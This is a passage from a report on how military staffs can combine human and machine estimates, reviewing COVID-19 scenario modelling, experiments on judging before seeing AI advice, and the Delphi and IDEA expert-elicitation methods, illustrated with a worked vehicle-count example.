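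The curves came from the Public Health England and Cambridge team, Imperial College London, the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, and the University of Warwick. SPI-M-O's *Long term winter scenarios preparatory working analysis* (2020) explains that the teams produced them between 9 and 19 October as groundwork for a new "reasonable worst case", a deliberately pessimistic planning scenario. The teams assumed that R started between 1.3 and 1.5, that winter would raise transmission by about 10%, and that the government would take no further action. They left out the local restrictions that began in mid-October. SPI-M-O thought the curves together pointed to about 2,000 deaths a day, and recommended using its six-week projections for the near future.

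By 31 October the highest curve was already too high. It implied about 1,000 deaths a day at the end of the month, when the actual average was about a quarter of that, according to the BBC's *Regulator criticises data used to justify lockdown* (2020). The Cambridge team had also updated its model and got a lower figure, which the briefing did not use. By then the government's published estimate of R was 1.1 to 1.3.

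The health minister Lord Bethell told the House of Lords that hospital admissions were doubling every 14 days at the start of October and every 20 days at the end (Hansard, 2020). Over six weeks, admissions would grow eightfold at the first rate and a little over fourfold at the second.

The UK government's *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference* (2020) puts the warning "these are scenarios - not predictions or forecasts" in capital letters beneath the slide's title, and Vallance repeated it aloud. The warning made little difference to the coverage. The Labour MP Graham Stringer told Vallance three days later that most people would take 4,000 deaths a day as the message.

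The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's transcript, *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks* (2020), contains the best criticism of the chart. Andrew Griffith, a Conservative MP, pointed out that the top curve peaked at almost double the next highest, while the other three peaked within about 20% of one another. Without the top curve, the chart would have needed a different scale. The outlier therefore supplied the number people remembered and squashed the three curves that agreed. Jeremy Hunt, a former health secretary, noticed that the chart showed deaths reaching two to four times their spring peak, while the next slide showed hospital admissions rising to only about 25% above theirs.

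Vallance called the top curve an outlier but refused to call it discredited. Whitty said he had never used projections beyond six weeks with ministers. Vallance then confirmed that the prime minister had seen the graph.

It is much harder to say whether the 4,000 figure changed the decision. Whitty said much of his advice rested on hospital counts, which had risen from 536 COVID patients in England on 7 September to more than 10,000. Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London said in the Science Media Centre's *Expert comment about one of the graphs shown* that even the latest projections, which allowed for the local restrictions, showed the second wave exceeding the first. A government that had never seen the chart could easily have announced the same lockdown. Nobody asked ministers for their own estimates before and after they saw it, so the episode is not evidence of anchoring in the strict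 sense. It does show that newspapers and MPs picked up the most extreme of the four numbers, whereas in the laboratory an extreme anchor made people rely more on the moderate one beside it.

The damage to trust is clearer. Lord Lilley said in the Lords that the errors all made the situation look more alarming. Bethell rejected this, and Vallance had a fair reply, since a similar scenario in September, of 50,000 cases and 200 deaths a day, had turned out close to the truth. But the six-week projections that Vallance called more reliable also contained an error. City A.M.'s *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown* reports that a correction lowered the upper end for early December from 1,500 deaths a day to just under 1,000.

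The statistics regulator complained more about openness than accuracy. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* (2020) notes that the government published its sources three days after the slides and had not shared the data and assumptions behind the worst case. The regulator asked governments to publish a model's outputs, methods and key assumptions when they cite it. Vallance (2020) replied in *Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19* that his office did not own the data, which sometimes caused delays.

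A staff could copy the regulator's rule almost word for word. Any estimate on a commander's slide should carry its date, its main assumptions and its record so far. In this case, viewers would have learned more from a single line, "implied 1,000 deaths a day by now, actual about 250", than from the capital letters. A worst case for deciding how many hospital beds or battalions to hold in reserve should also go on a separate slide from the estimate of the likely outcome, because people shown a worst case tend to shift their best guess towards it.

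### Estimating, talking and estimating again

American modellers tested a more careful way of getting several estimates. For *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (2023), Shea, Borchering and colleagues recruited 16 teams with 17 models in May 2020. Each team projected six months in an imaginary US county of 100,000 people under four policies: keep non-essential workplaces closed, reopen when cases fell to a small percentage of their peak, reopen two weeks after the peak, or reopen at once. For each policy, the teams gave full probability distributions for infections, deaths, peak hospital admissions, the chance of a new outbreak and the number of days workplaces were closed.

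The teams worked separately in the first round. They then saw everyone's results without names, so that nobody would defer to a famous group, and joined a discussion led by an independent facilitator before running their models again. Similar procedures have a longer history in defence, but Shea and colleagues had the unusual aim of using the second round to remove differences in how teams had understood the question while preserving real scientific disagreement.

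This was necessary even for a question that required no epidemiology: how many days workplaces would be closed if they stayed closed from 15 May to 15 November. The answer is 184, but first-round answers varied widely because some teams counted from the first stay-at-home order or the declaration of emergency, and one gave partial weight to essential businesses. All the teams agreed in the second round. The discussion also revealed that several models never reached the reopening trigger, then 1% of peak cases, so in those models reopening at the trigger was the same as staying closed. Shea and colleagues raised the trigger to 5%.

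The models still projected widely different numbers of infections under immediate reopening, and a single model typically covered less than half of the uncertainty in the combined result. But they mostly ranked the policies in the same order. The combined median was 48,100 infections with immediate reopening and 8,527 with continued closure.

That may be the paper's most valuable finding for a commander. Five models might give estimates ranging from 240 to 400 vehicles in the valley and still all rank a plan with a second battalion above one without. A ranking also gives the staff no vehicle count to anchor on. But a ranking isn't enough where a threshold matters. Median peak hospital admissions were similar under continued closure and under reopening two weeks after the peak, but the chance of needing more than the county's 200 beds was 11% with continued closure and 34% with reopening.

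Shea and colleagues compared the final projections with 84 real counties of similar size that had stayed closed. The median county reported 48 deaths, against a projected median of 73. The middle half of counties reported between 27 and 71, against a projected 12 to 228, so the projected range contained the real one but was about five times as wide. The experiment shows that discussion led the forecasters to answer the same question, but not that it made their forecasts more accurate, because no comparison group estimated twice without a discussion.

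The work led to the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which has supplied projections from many teams to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention since December 2020. These projections were conditional, showing what would follow if, for example, fewer people got vaccinated or a new variant spread faster. A separate American effort combined ordinary forecasts of case numbers. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* found that the combined forecast, like the models in it, was overconfident, especially when cases were rising or falling fast. The models tended to fail together in those weeks, when governments most want help.

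### How many lines to draw

*Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions* (2022), by Lace Padilla and colleagues, tests how the number of models on a chart affects the public's perception of risk. In the first experiment, 1,200 Californians each saw one of 16 charts of the same deaths data. Some charts had separate lines for 35 models, some only their average, and others a 50% or 95% interval. People rated the risk to themselves and others before and after seeing the chart. Charts with six or more models raised these ratings more than the other forecast charts did.

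In a companion paper, *Multiple Forecast Visualizations*, Padilla and colleagues ran three studies with 1,299 people and measured their trust and their ability to predict the trend. Trust rose with the number of forecast lines and levelled off at six to nine. People also trusted the plainest charts, including a single line and a 95% interval. But people shown the 95% interval were the most likely to make predictions that did not match what happened next. People trusted 50% and 25% intervals nearly as much, which suggests that they were responding to the look of the band rather than its stated probability.

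For a staff, showing more lines may therefore increase trust without improving accuracy, and may make an unchanged threat look worse. But the participants were members of the public judging a disease they were living through, and officers who practise with a display may learn to read it properly. The Australian government's forecasters found a simple compromise, which was to draw a few randomly chosen trajectories over the interval. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that this helped stop readers from mistaking the interval's edges for forecasts. That judgment is based on conversations with users over 152 weekly reports, not on a formal test.

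### The price in people and days

Shea and colleagues asked each team how much time it had spent. The median was 64 hours, a quarter of the teams spent 100 or more, and one spent 1,000. In total the teams spent more than 1,500 hours, or most of a working year for one person, and few had funding for the work. First-round results arrived about a month after the project began and final results about a month later. The Scenario Modeling Hub got much faster with practice. It completed 13 rounds in just over a year, and during the Omicron wave it produced two sets of results a little over two weeks apart.

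Waiting for agreement also causes delay. Ferguson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that Imperial published its first estimate of the infection fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die, on 11 February 2020. SPI-M-O required comparable estimates from several independent groups, and the figure did not enter its consensus statement until after 1 March. Ferguson led the Imperial group, so he is not a neutral source, but the dates are clear. The epidemic was doubling every few days, so a delay of 19 days or more was very damaging.

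A headquarters would not need anything like 1,500 hours. Much of the American effort went into adapting models to questions they had not been built for, and a staff whose models already run could collect and average their estimates in seconds. The staff would still need to agree on definitions, such as whether "vehicles" includes trailers, wrecks and trucks parked under nets, and whether the count refers to now or to dawn. An hour spent on this before an operation would probably help more than a sixth model, and the staff could reuse the definitions the next day. Shea and colleagues also suggest using the first round as an interim answer when a decision cannot wait. A commander could act on a provisional average at noon and receive the corrected one in the evening, as long as the noon slide shows the time of its estimates.

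## Judging before seeing the machine's answer: ten datasets reanalysed

Shea and colleagues had their modelling teams work alone before anyone saw the others' results. An independent-first procedure applies the same rule to a person and a machine. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues used ten existing datasets to compare a version of this rule with the usual arrangement, in which an AI advises and a person decides. Keeping the two judgments separate raised accuracy by 4.45 percentage points overall, but lowered it in the cases where the AI was wrong, which are the cases that make people want to hide the machine's figure.

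### A second person for the disagreements

The procedure, which Berger and colleagues call the hybrid confirmation tree, has three steps:

1. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without the AI's help, and that answer decides.

The datasets contain more than 41,000 yes-or-no judgments by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. Doctors diagnosed skin lesions and growths in the colon. Other participants looked for deepfake videos, false headlines and fake hotel reviews, classified beer and book reviews as positive or negative, or predicted whether offenders would be rearrested.

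Nobody used the tree in these studies. Berger and colleagues took the judgments that people had made without AI, formed every pair of people for each case, and worked out what the tree would have decided. They compared its accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. The share of cases that needed a tiebreaker ranged from 22% for book reviews to 49% for hotel reviews.

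The simulated tiebreakers did not know that anyone disagreed. In a headquarters, the second officer would usually know why someone had called, and might hear what the first officer and the machine thought. The second officer's judgment would then be less independent, and the tree depends on that independence to work.

In the five datasets where the same people had judged with and without advice, the weakest third gained most from the tree (8 points, against 1.9 for the strongest third). The tiebreaker's skill mattered more. With a tiebreaker from the strongest third, people did 6 to 17 points better than with AI advice, but with one from the weakest third they did 1 to 3 points worse. A section with few experienced officers should therefore reserve them as tiebreakers.

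The tree still beat AI advice in 11 of 16 comparisons when the advice came with an explanation of the AI's reasoning, and it lost in three. All three losses were on hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51% of the time and so made poor tiebreakers.

### Gains when the machine is right, losses when it is wrong

Across the ten datasets the AI was right 77% of the time. The table separates those cases from the rest.

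| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tree's accuracy compared with an advised person's | +10.4 points | −11.9 points |
| Tree's accuracy compared with an unaided person's | +15.9 points | −17.2 points |
| After a disagreement, tiebreaker gives the right answer | 71% | 47% |
| After a disagreement, advised person ends with the right answer | 34% | 80% |

The last row shows that people mostly kept their own answer when the AI contradicted them. This helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. Because the AI was right more often, it hurt them overall.

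Berger and colleagues separate two faults here, reluctance to take advice and inability to tell good advice from bad. They measure the second with a statistic from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(\text{share of right advice accepted}) - z(\text{share of wrong advice accepted})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. A person who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a $d'$ of 0. Accepting 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice gives a $d'$ of 2. The shares in the table, 34% and 20%, give about 0.4, so people could barely tell the difference.

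The tree avoids asking people to judge the advice, but it has a weakness of its own. When the AI is right, the tree reaches the right answer if either person does. When the AI is wrong, both people must be right. Let $p$ be each person's chance of being right and $q$ the AI's. If all three judge independently, the tree's accuracy is

$$q\left[1-(1-p)^2\right] + (1-q)\,p^2$$

With $p = 0.7$, the tree is right 91% of the time when the AI is right and 49% of the time when the AI is wrong. Under independence, the tree's overall accuracy is greater than $p$, the accuracy of an unaided person, whenever the AI's accuracy $q$ is above one half.

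Real people and machines are less independent than that. After a disagreement in which the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker was right only 47% of the time, because cases that mislead a machine tend to mislead people too. If the gain of 10.4 points and the loss of 11.9 points held everywhere, the tree would beat advice only when the AI was right in more than about 53% of cases. That threshold is rough, and in the study of headlines the tree still beat advice with an AI that was right 52% of the time.

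Now suppose the question is whether there are more than 350 vehicles in the valley. There are fewer, but decoys have misled the machine into answering yes. Suppose also that an officer who never sees the machine's answer is right 70% of the time. An officer who records an answer and then sees the machine's is right about 56% of the time, assuming that people keep correct answers at the 80% rate in the table. The tree is right 49% of the time, and less if the decoys also fool the officers. Three officers who vote without the machine are right 78% of the time.

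The tree is not a good safeguard for a staff that mainly fears a faulty or biased estimate, because it gives the machine a vote equal to each officer's. That works well over many routine cases if the machine is usually right, but a good record on those cases is a poor guide to its accuracy when an enemy is trying to deceive it.

### Changing only the order

In three of the ten datasets (rearrests, deepfakes and one of the two on skin cancer), the advised people had recorded an answer before they saw the AI's. The 4.45 points therefore don't measure the effect of order. They probably come more from the fact that the person settling the disagreement had no earlier answer to defend. Isolating the effect of order requires giving people the same advice either before or after they judge.

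Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) did this with simulated court cases in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They modelled the task on RisCanvi, software that officials in Catalonia use to assess prison inmates' risk of reoffending. The officials see its rating first and then confirm or modify it, and according to one report they disagree only 3.2% of the time. Only about 18% of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend.

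In the first experiment, 150 Spanish participants read three cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half the participants saw the rating before judging, and the others judged first.

In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged first gave the right verdict before seeing the AI's rating, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. The gap narrowed when the independent-first group saw the rating and had to confirm or modify it. Only 43.2% of them then gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the advice-first group at the same stage, and the difference was not significant.

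The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, three of them with a wrong AI rating. Participants gave their own judgments on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses suggested innocence and the AI suggested guilt, the average probability of guilt was 18 among people who judged before seeing the rating and 28 among people who saw it first. When the witnesses suggested guilt and the AI suggested innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. The wrong rating had moved people's judgments by about 10 points. But once both groups had seen the rating, 31% of those who judged first and 30% of those who saw the rating first got all three of these cases right.

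So judging first kept the machine's answer from influencing people's first answer, but not their final one. If officers are allowed to overwrite their estimate after they see the machine's, the commander could end up with no more independent information than if they had seen the machine's estimate from the start. The software should keep the original figure and show it to the commander. Agudo and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which the AI offers a second opinion and a third party settles any discrepancy, but they did not test it.

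Experts were less affected. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment with each X-ray, and eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing it. The final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the advice-first group and 89% in the independent-first group. The gap is small partly because most findings were absent and easy to rule out. When the AI marked a finding as present, the advice-first group reported it 71% of the time and the independent-first group 65%.

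The software displayed the AI's confidence in each finding and added a red triangle if it was 60% or more. The triangle affected how often people reported findings, beyond the effect of the confidence figure. The advice-first group reported 20% of findings with confidence just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% in the independent-first group. A planning system that displays "320 vehicles" and turns on a warning light above some threshold may therefore anchor officers twice, and the light may influence them more than the number justifies.

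Overall accuracy was 91% for advice-first and 90% for independent-first, and the AI alone reached 94%. For the findings on which experts agree most, the advice-first group was right more often when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less often when the AI was wrong (62% against 66%). Order therefore involves the same kind of trade-off as the tree, but smaller and in the opposite direction. In a later, unplanned analysis, Fogliato and colleagues found that order had almost no effect for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists took more trouble over them.

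In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019), 1,156 online workers estimated the chance that a defendant released before trial would be arrested again or miss the court date, and another 732 estimated the chance that a borrower would default. They answered in steps of 10 percentage points and sometimes saw an algorithm's estimate. Each answer's score was one minus the squared error, so someone who always answered 50% would score 0.75.

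| | Pretrial release | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People who never saw the algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the algorithm's estimate with the case | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Independent-first, before seeing the estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Independent-first, after seeing the estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Independent-first gave the best human scores in both tasks, ahead of four other ways of presenting the estimate, including with an explanation and with immediate feedback on the outcome. It also did the most to reduce a racial bias in how people used the algorithm. When the algorithm's estimate was higher than their own, people raised their estimates more for black defendants than for white ones. Independent-first shrank that gap from 0.38 to 0.07 on a scale similar to weight of advice. But it improved accuracy by only about 1% over showing the estimate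 with the case.

Even before they saw the algorithm's estimate for a case, independent-first participants gave more accurate answers than people who never saw the algorithm. This suggests that they had learned from its estimates of earlier defendants and borrowers. Such learning improves accuracy but makes people's estimates less independent of the algorithm's. An officer who records an estimate every morning and then reads the machine's may come to count vehicles the way the machine does, and so also mistake decoys for vehicles.

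*Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment closer to staff work, in which people make repeated forecasts in a task inspired by aviation. The experiment varies whether they or the AI go first and whether they get a warning about the AI's accuracy. The study is still in progress, and the paper reports no results.

### Three ways to make people think first

Recording an estimate is one of several methods that researchers call cognitive forcing, which means interrupting a quick decision so that people reason about it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three of them. Their analysis included 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI named the right ingredient 75% of the time.

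Buçinca and colleagues compared people who saw an AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately with three other groups. The first group had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. The second saw it only if they clicked a button. The third had to wait 30 seconds, watching a message that the AI was processing the image. Some of the people who saw the suggestion immediately also learned how confident the AI was.

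When the AI was wrong, people with cognitive forcing found the right ingredient 27% of the time, against 8% for people who saw the suggestion at once. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Across all questions, the forced and unforced groups were about equally accurate, at 57% and 56%. The three forcing methods did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence that writing down an answer works better than a plain delay.

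Users mildly disliked the forcing designs. On a five-point scale, they rated these designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but neither difference was significant. A clearer pattern was that people who trusted and liked a system more did worse when its suggestions were wrong. A commander who chooses the display that officers prefer may therefore end up with the one whose mistakes they are least likely to catch.

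Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing helped participants who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who enjoy it less. In the first group, it raised the share of fully correct answers on questions where the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. In the second group, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. A tired officer at the end of a shift may respond more like the second group.

### When people discount good advice

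The strongest objection to having people judge first is that they then cling to their own estimates. Ilan Yaniv and Shoham Choshen-Hillel found in 2012 that people who form their own view first discount good advice. The veterinary radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's, about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed, even though the AI was more accurate.

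The independent-first group also treated disagreement with the AI as less of a warning. When these radiologists reported an urgent finding that the AI had not marked, they said they would consult a colleague in 9% of cases, compared with 22% in the advice-first group. They found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the advice-first group. If officers behave the same way, a headquarters that withholds the machine's figure could pay for a system whose output its staff ignore.

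*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) suggests that judging first is not the only reason people move so little towards a machine's estimate. In its experiment, 1,096 new participants did Green and Chen's task of predicting defendants' behaviour. Each judged 50 defendants, recording their own estimate first. One group then always saw the algorithm's estimate and moved only 32% of the way towards it. Another group saw it only when a second model, trained on earlier people's answers, predicted that it would help, which was for 37% of defendants. That group moved 81% of the way, and its average score rose from 0.770 to 0.781.

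A third group saw the estimate at random moments and still moved 77% of the way toward it. So most of the change came from getting advice only occasionally, regardless of when it appeared. People may have taken the appearance of advice as a sign that they had made a mistake. This is useful when the system times its advice well but dangerous otherwise, because people followed badly timed advice almost as readily. The group with random timing scored 0.755, worse than people who always saw the estimate.

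In the valley, the machine is more accurate than the officers. An officer who first estimates 200 vehicles, then moves 32% of the way towards the machine's estimate of 320, reports 238, and the error has a standard deviation of 43 vehicles. An officer who moves 81% of the way reports 297, and the standard deviation falls to 34.

Noti and Chen's data also support the worry about lost independence. They measured how much the distribution of people's first estimates differed from the distribution of the algorithm's, with 0 meaning the two were identical. The difference was 0.92 for people who never saw the algorithm's estimates and 0.32 for people who always saw them after giving their own.

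Christina Rader, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick found in 2015 that people who see advice before judging sometimes push away from it. They start at the advised number and adjust, so they are less likely to end up very close to it than people who judge first. An officer who starts at 320 and comes down to 290 after thinking about decoys has been anchored, but lands nearer the best estimate of 283 than the officer who started at 200 and reported 238. This does not support showing the advice first when the machine is bad, because a partial adjustment away from its number would still leave most of the error.

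### Quantities, staff and time

Much of this evidence comes from tasks with categorical answers. Answers in the ten datasets, the X-ray tasks and the meal tasks were either right or wrong. In Agudo and colleagues' second experiment, people gave numbers but the AI gave only "high" or "low". In the studies by Green and Chen and by Noti and Chen, both people and the AI gave numbers, but these were probabilities, not counts.

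The tree does not translate easily into quantities. Estimates of 200 and 320 vehicles are far apart, but both are below 350, so they would count as agreement on the battalion and the staff would never call the second officer. The staff could instead call the second officer whenever the first two figures differ by more than an agreed amount, and report the middle one of the three. If the second officer said 230, the report would be 230. With the error sizes assumed for the valley, the best weighted average of the three would be about 271, since the machine is more accurate than either officer. For quantities, averaging the separate estimates seems better than holding a vote, and it needs no tiebreaker. The tree suits yes-or-no questions, such as whether the bridge is intact.

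The tree needs a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, so 100 decisions take 122 to 149 human judgments, compared with 100 for AI advice. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with a vote by three people on six datasets, two of them forecasts of geopolitical events. The tree used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than the vote and was up to 10 points more accurate. But when the machine's judgments closely matched people's, the tree could not beat both the vote and the machine alone. A headquarters where everyone works from the same images would probably be close to that case.

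Judging first may add little time. Radiologists in the two groups averaged 189 and 191 seconds per X-ray, although the independent-first group felt that the AI had slowed them down. The experiment had only 19 participants, whose individual averages ranged from about one minute to more than six, so it could easily have missed a modest delay.

The harder part in a headquarters would be keeping the machine's figure hidden. A radiologist works alone at a screen, but a machine estimate on a wall display or in the morning briefing reaches everyone at once. The section could ask one officer to write down their own estimate before the briefing, which takes a few minutes and needs no new software.

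## The RAND bombing estimates: private figures first, then comparison

In 1951 the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, reported seven experts' estimates of how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer collected the estimates by questionnaire rather than in a meeting, sent information back to the experts, and asked again. The first answers ran from 50 bombs to 5,000, and the last from 167 to 360. The procedure, now called the Delphi method, applied an independent-first rule to a military quantity decades before staff could be asked to make their own estimates before seeing an AI's. The final range was never tested against a real outcome, so the study shows that the experts came closer to agreement but not whether they came closer to the truth.

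### What the experts knew and what they did not

The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in how buildings and machinery withstand bombing, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* describes their task as estimating what it would take to destroy the United States. The actual question was narrower. According to FactorDaily's *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?*, they were asked how many 20-kiloton bombs, roughly the Hiroshima size, would cut American munitions output to a quarter of its level. The report stayed secret for ten years, and the public account is *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963).

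The experts answered five questionnaires, about a week apart. Each expert gave a number and the reasoning behind it. Between rounds, Dalkey and Helmer passed on data that an expert had asked for, such as steel output, and considerations that an expert had raised, such as whether power lines could bring in electricity from undamaged areas. They tried to present each consideration without revealing its author's conclusion, so that an expert could learn that power lines mattered without learning that a colleague had answered 5,000.

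The original study called this a "deliberate attempt to avoid" round-table discussion, in a passage quoted by the software blog Shape of Code. Dalkey and Helmer's reasons, quoted by the reference site Sustainability Methods, were that experts who confront each other form hasty opinions, close their minds to new ideas, give way to persuasive speakers, and show "a tendency to defend a stand once taken". People who make a judgment before they see a machine's answer are also prone to defending it. Delphi's remedy is to keep estimates private. An officer loses face by changing an estimate from 200 vehicles to 280 after announcing the first number to the whole room, but not if only the facilitator has read it. Rank also matters, because if a colonel speaks first, the colonel's number becomes an anchor for everyone else in the room.

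The largest answer was 100 times the smallest at first, but only a little over twice the smallest at the end. The narrower range did not settle the matter among those with a stake in it. According to heise online, the Air Force, which had the long-range bombers, welcomed the report, and the Navy rejected it.

### When the feedback is itself an anchor

Delphi soon began giving panels numbers as well as reasons, and those numbers are anchors. In the version that *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* describes (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967; the same Olaf Helmer), the panel sees the interquartile range, which is the middle half of its answers. Anyone outside that range has to defend their answer or reconsider it. Moving inside the range is less work than writing a defence, so the procedure adds to the pressure that people outside an adviser's interval already felt in Gaertig and Simmons's studies.

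In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested the effect of such feedback by having 144 people answer factual questions five times in a row. Between rounds, some saw the average of the others' answers, some saw all the answers, and a control group saw nothing, so the researchers could separate the effect of feedback from the effect of thinking again. Bownds (2011), in *Social influence undermines "The Wisdom of Crowds"*, quotes their names for three results. In the "social influence effect", the answers moved closer together without the group's error shrinking. In the "range reduction effect", the truth ended up nearer the edge of the group's answers. In the "confidence effect", people became more confident but no more accurate.

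All three are easy to reproduce in the valley. Suppose three officers estimate 170, 200 and 230 vehicles, and the true number is 225. After seeing that their average is 200, each moves halfway towards it, to 185, 200 and 215. The average is still 25 vehicles too low, and the range of their estimates no longer includes the true number. The officers will feel better informed, but two of them would get a worse score for the range they now believe in. If we checked each officer separately, the discussion would seem to have worked, because their average individual error fell from 28 vehicles to 25.

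Suppose instead that the officer who said 230 had noticed unusual fuel traffic, and the facilitator passes on that fact without the number. If the other two move to 200 and 215 because of it, the average rises to 215 and the section's error falls to 10. The officers converge by half in both cases, but here they do so by sharing evidence rather than copying each other's numbers. If the enemy staged the fuel traffic, though, sharing it would mislead all three. Dalkey and Helmer's original rule also gives some power over the result to the facilitator, who chooses which considerations to pass on.

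The effect of feedback therefore depends on people's initial estimates. Converging does little harm when the group's average is already close to the truth, but when the average is far off, it removes the dissenting estimates that might have warned the commander.

### Fifty years of argument over the method

RAND's own experiments were more favourable to Delphi than Lorenz's. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that answers usually converged, mostly between the first round and the second, and that where RAND could check accuracy, it improved over the rounds. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports that anonymous feedback improved the accuracy of a group's estimates more often than not. How much people revised depended on how far their answers were from the group's median and from the true answer. Anchoring would produce the dependence on the median, but the dependence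 on the truth suggests that people with poor answers had some idea that their answers were poor. This is the best reason to expect a second round to help.

Five years later RAND also published the harshest criticism of Delphi. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) called the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted it replaced with properly tested questionnaires. By then the government was already using Delphi on questions whose answers could not be checked, as in the CIA's *A Delphi Examination of Future Soviet Strategic Military Objectives* (1971).

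Part of the dispute is about the purpose of the last round. In *Delphi*, Dalkey says that the method does not seek unanimity, that a spread of final answers is normal, and that the panel's result is the median. The median is a sensible choice for numbers like these. In a panel of seven, one answer of 5,000 adds 714 bombs to the average, about twice the highest final estimate, but it affects the median no more than an answer of 400 would.

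A narrow spread does not show that estimates are accurate. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined expert panels whose questions later had known answers and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well the panel performed. A headquarters that uses several rounds should therefore keep the spread from the first round and show it to the commander alongside the final one. A commander told only that the estimates ran from 167 to 360 would plan differently from one who also knew that the same seven people had started between 50 and 5,000.

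### Lowest, highest, best guess, confidence

Ecologists and biosecurity researchers have since combined parts of Delphi with open discussion. They call the result the IDEA protocol, for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) outlines it, and Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, give the instructions in full. It works like this:

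1. The experts make sure that they understand the question in the same way.
2. Each one privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds.
3. A facilitator shows everybody the answers without names.
4. The group discusses why the answers differ.
5. Each expert privately answers again, and the facilitator averages the answers.

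The discussion is there to bring out evidence and differences in interpretation, and nobody has to agree at the end of it.

Each officer gives the bounds before the best guess so that the best guess cannot anchor the range. The officer first names the lowest plausible number, which requires thinking about the empty assembly area, and then the highest, which requires thinking about the long column on the northern road. The officer then makes a best guess with evidence on both sides in mind.

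The order alone made little difference in Mandel and colleagues' experiments. Asking experts how confident they are in their ranges has better support. In 2010 Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues compared this with the usual practice of asking for a range at a fixed probability, such as 80%. Experts who chose their own bounds and then rated their confidence in them were less overconfident. The 80% ranges calculated from those ratings contained the true value about 68% of the time, which is still too low but much closer to 80% than the ranges Tversky and Kahneman collected.

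Since each person states a different confidence, the facilitator has to put the ranges on one scale before averaging them. If $L$, $U$ and $B$ are an officer's lowest value, highest value and best guess, and $C$ is the stated confidence in percent, Hemming and colleagues stretch or shrink the range in proportion:

$$L_{80} = B - (B-L)\,\frac{80}{C}, \qquad U_{80} = B + (U-B)\,\frac{80}{C}$$

Here is how three officers might answer about the valley:

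| Officer | Lowest | Highest | Best guess | Confidence | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 300 | 200 | 60% | 93 to 333 |
| B | 130 | 400 | 230 | 90% | 141 to 381 |
| C | 120 | 240 | 170 | 80% | 120 to 240 |
| Average | | | 200 | | 118 to 318 |

Officers A and C disagree about how uncertain the count is by more than the widths of their ranges suggest. A's original range is 1.5 times as wide as C's, and A was only 60% sure of it. The proportional rule is approximate. If A's uncertainty followed a bell curve, the range would need to grow by a factor of 1.52, but the rule uses 1.33.

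The averaged range ends at 318, well short of the 350 at which the commander needs a second battalion, but B thought 400 was plausible. A facilitator needs to see the whole table, not just the bottom row, to notice this and know which question to ask in the discussion.

### The machine as a fourth panel member

RAND and the ecologists designed these procedures for people, so adding a machine is an extrapolation. The natural time to add it is after the first private round, once the officers' estimates are on record. The facilitator can then add the machine's figure of 320, with its 80% range of 269 to 371, to the table as another row.

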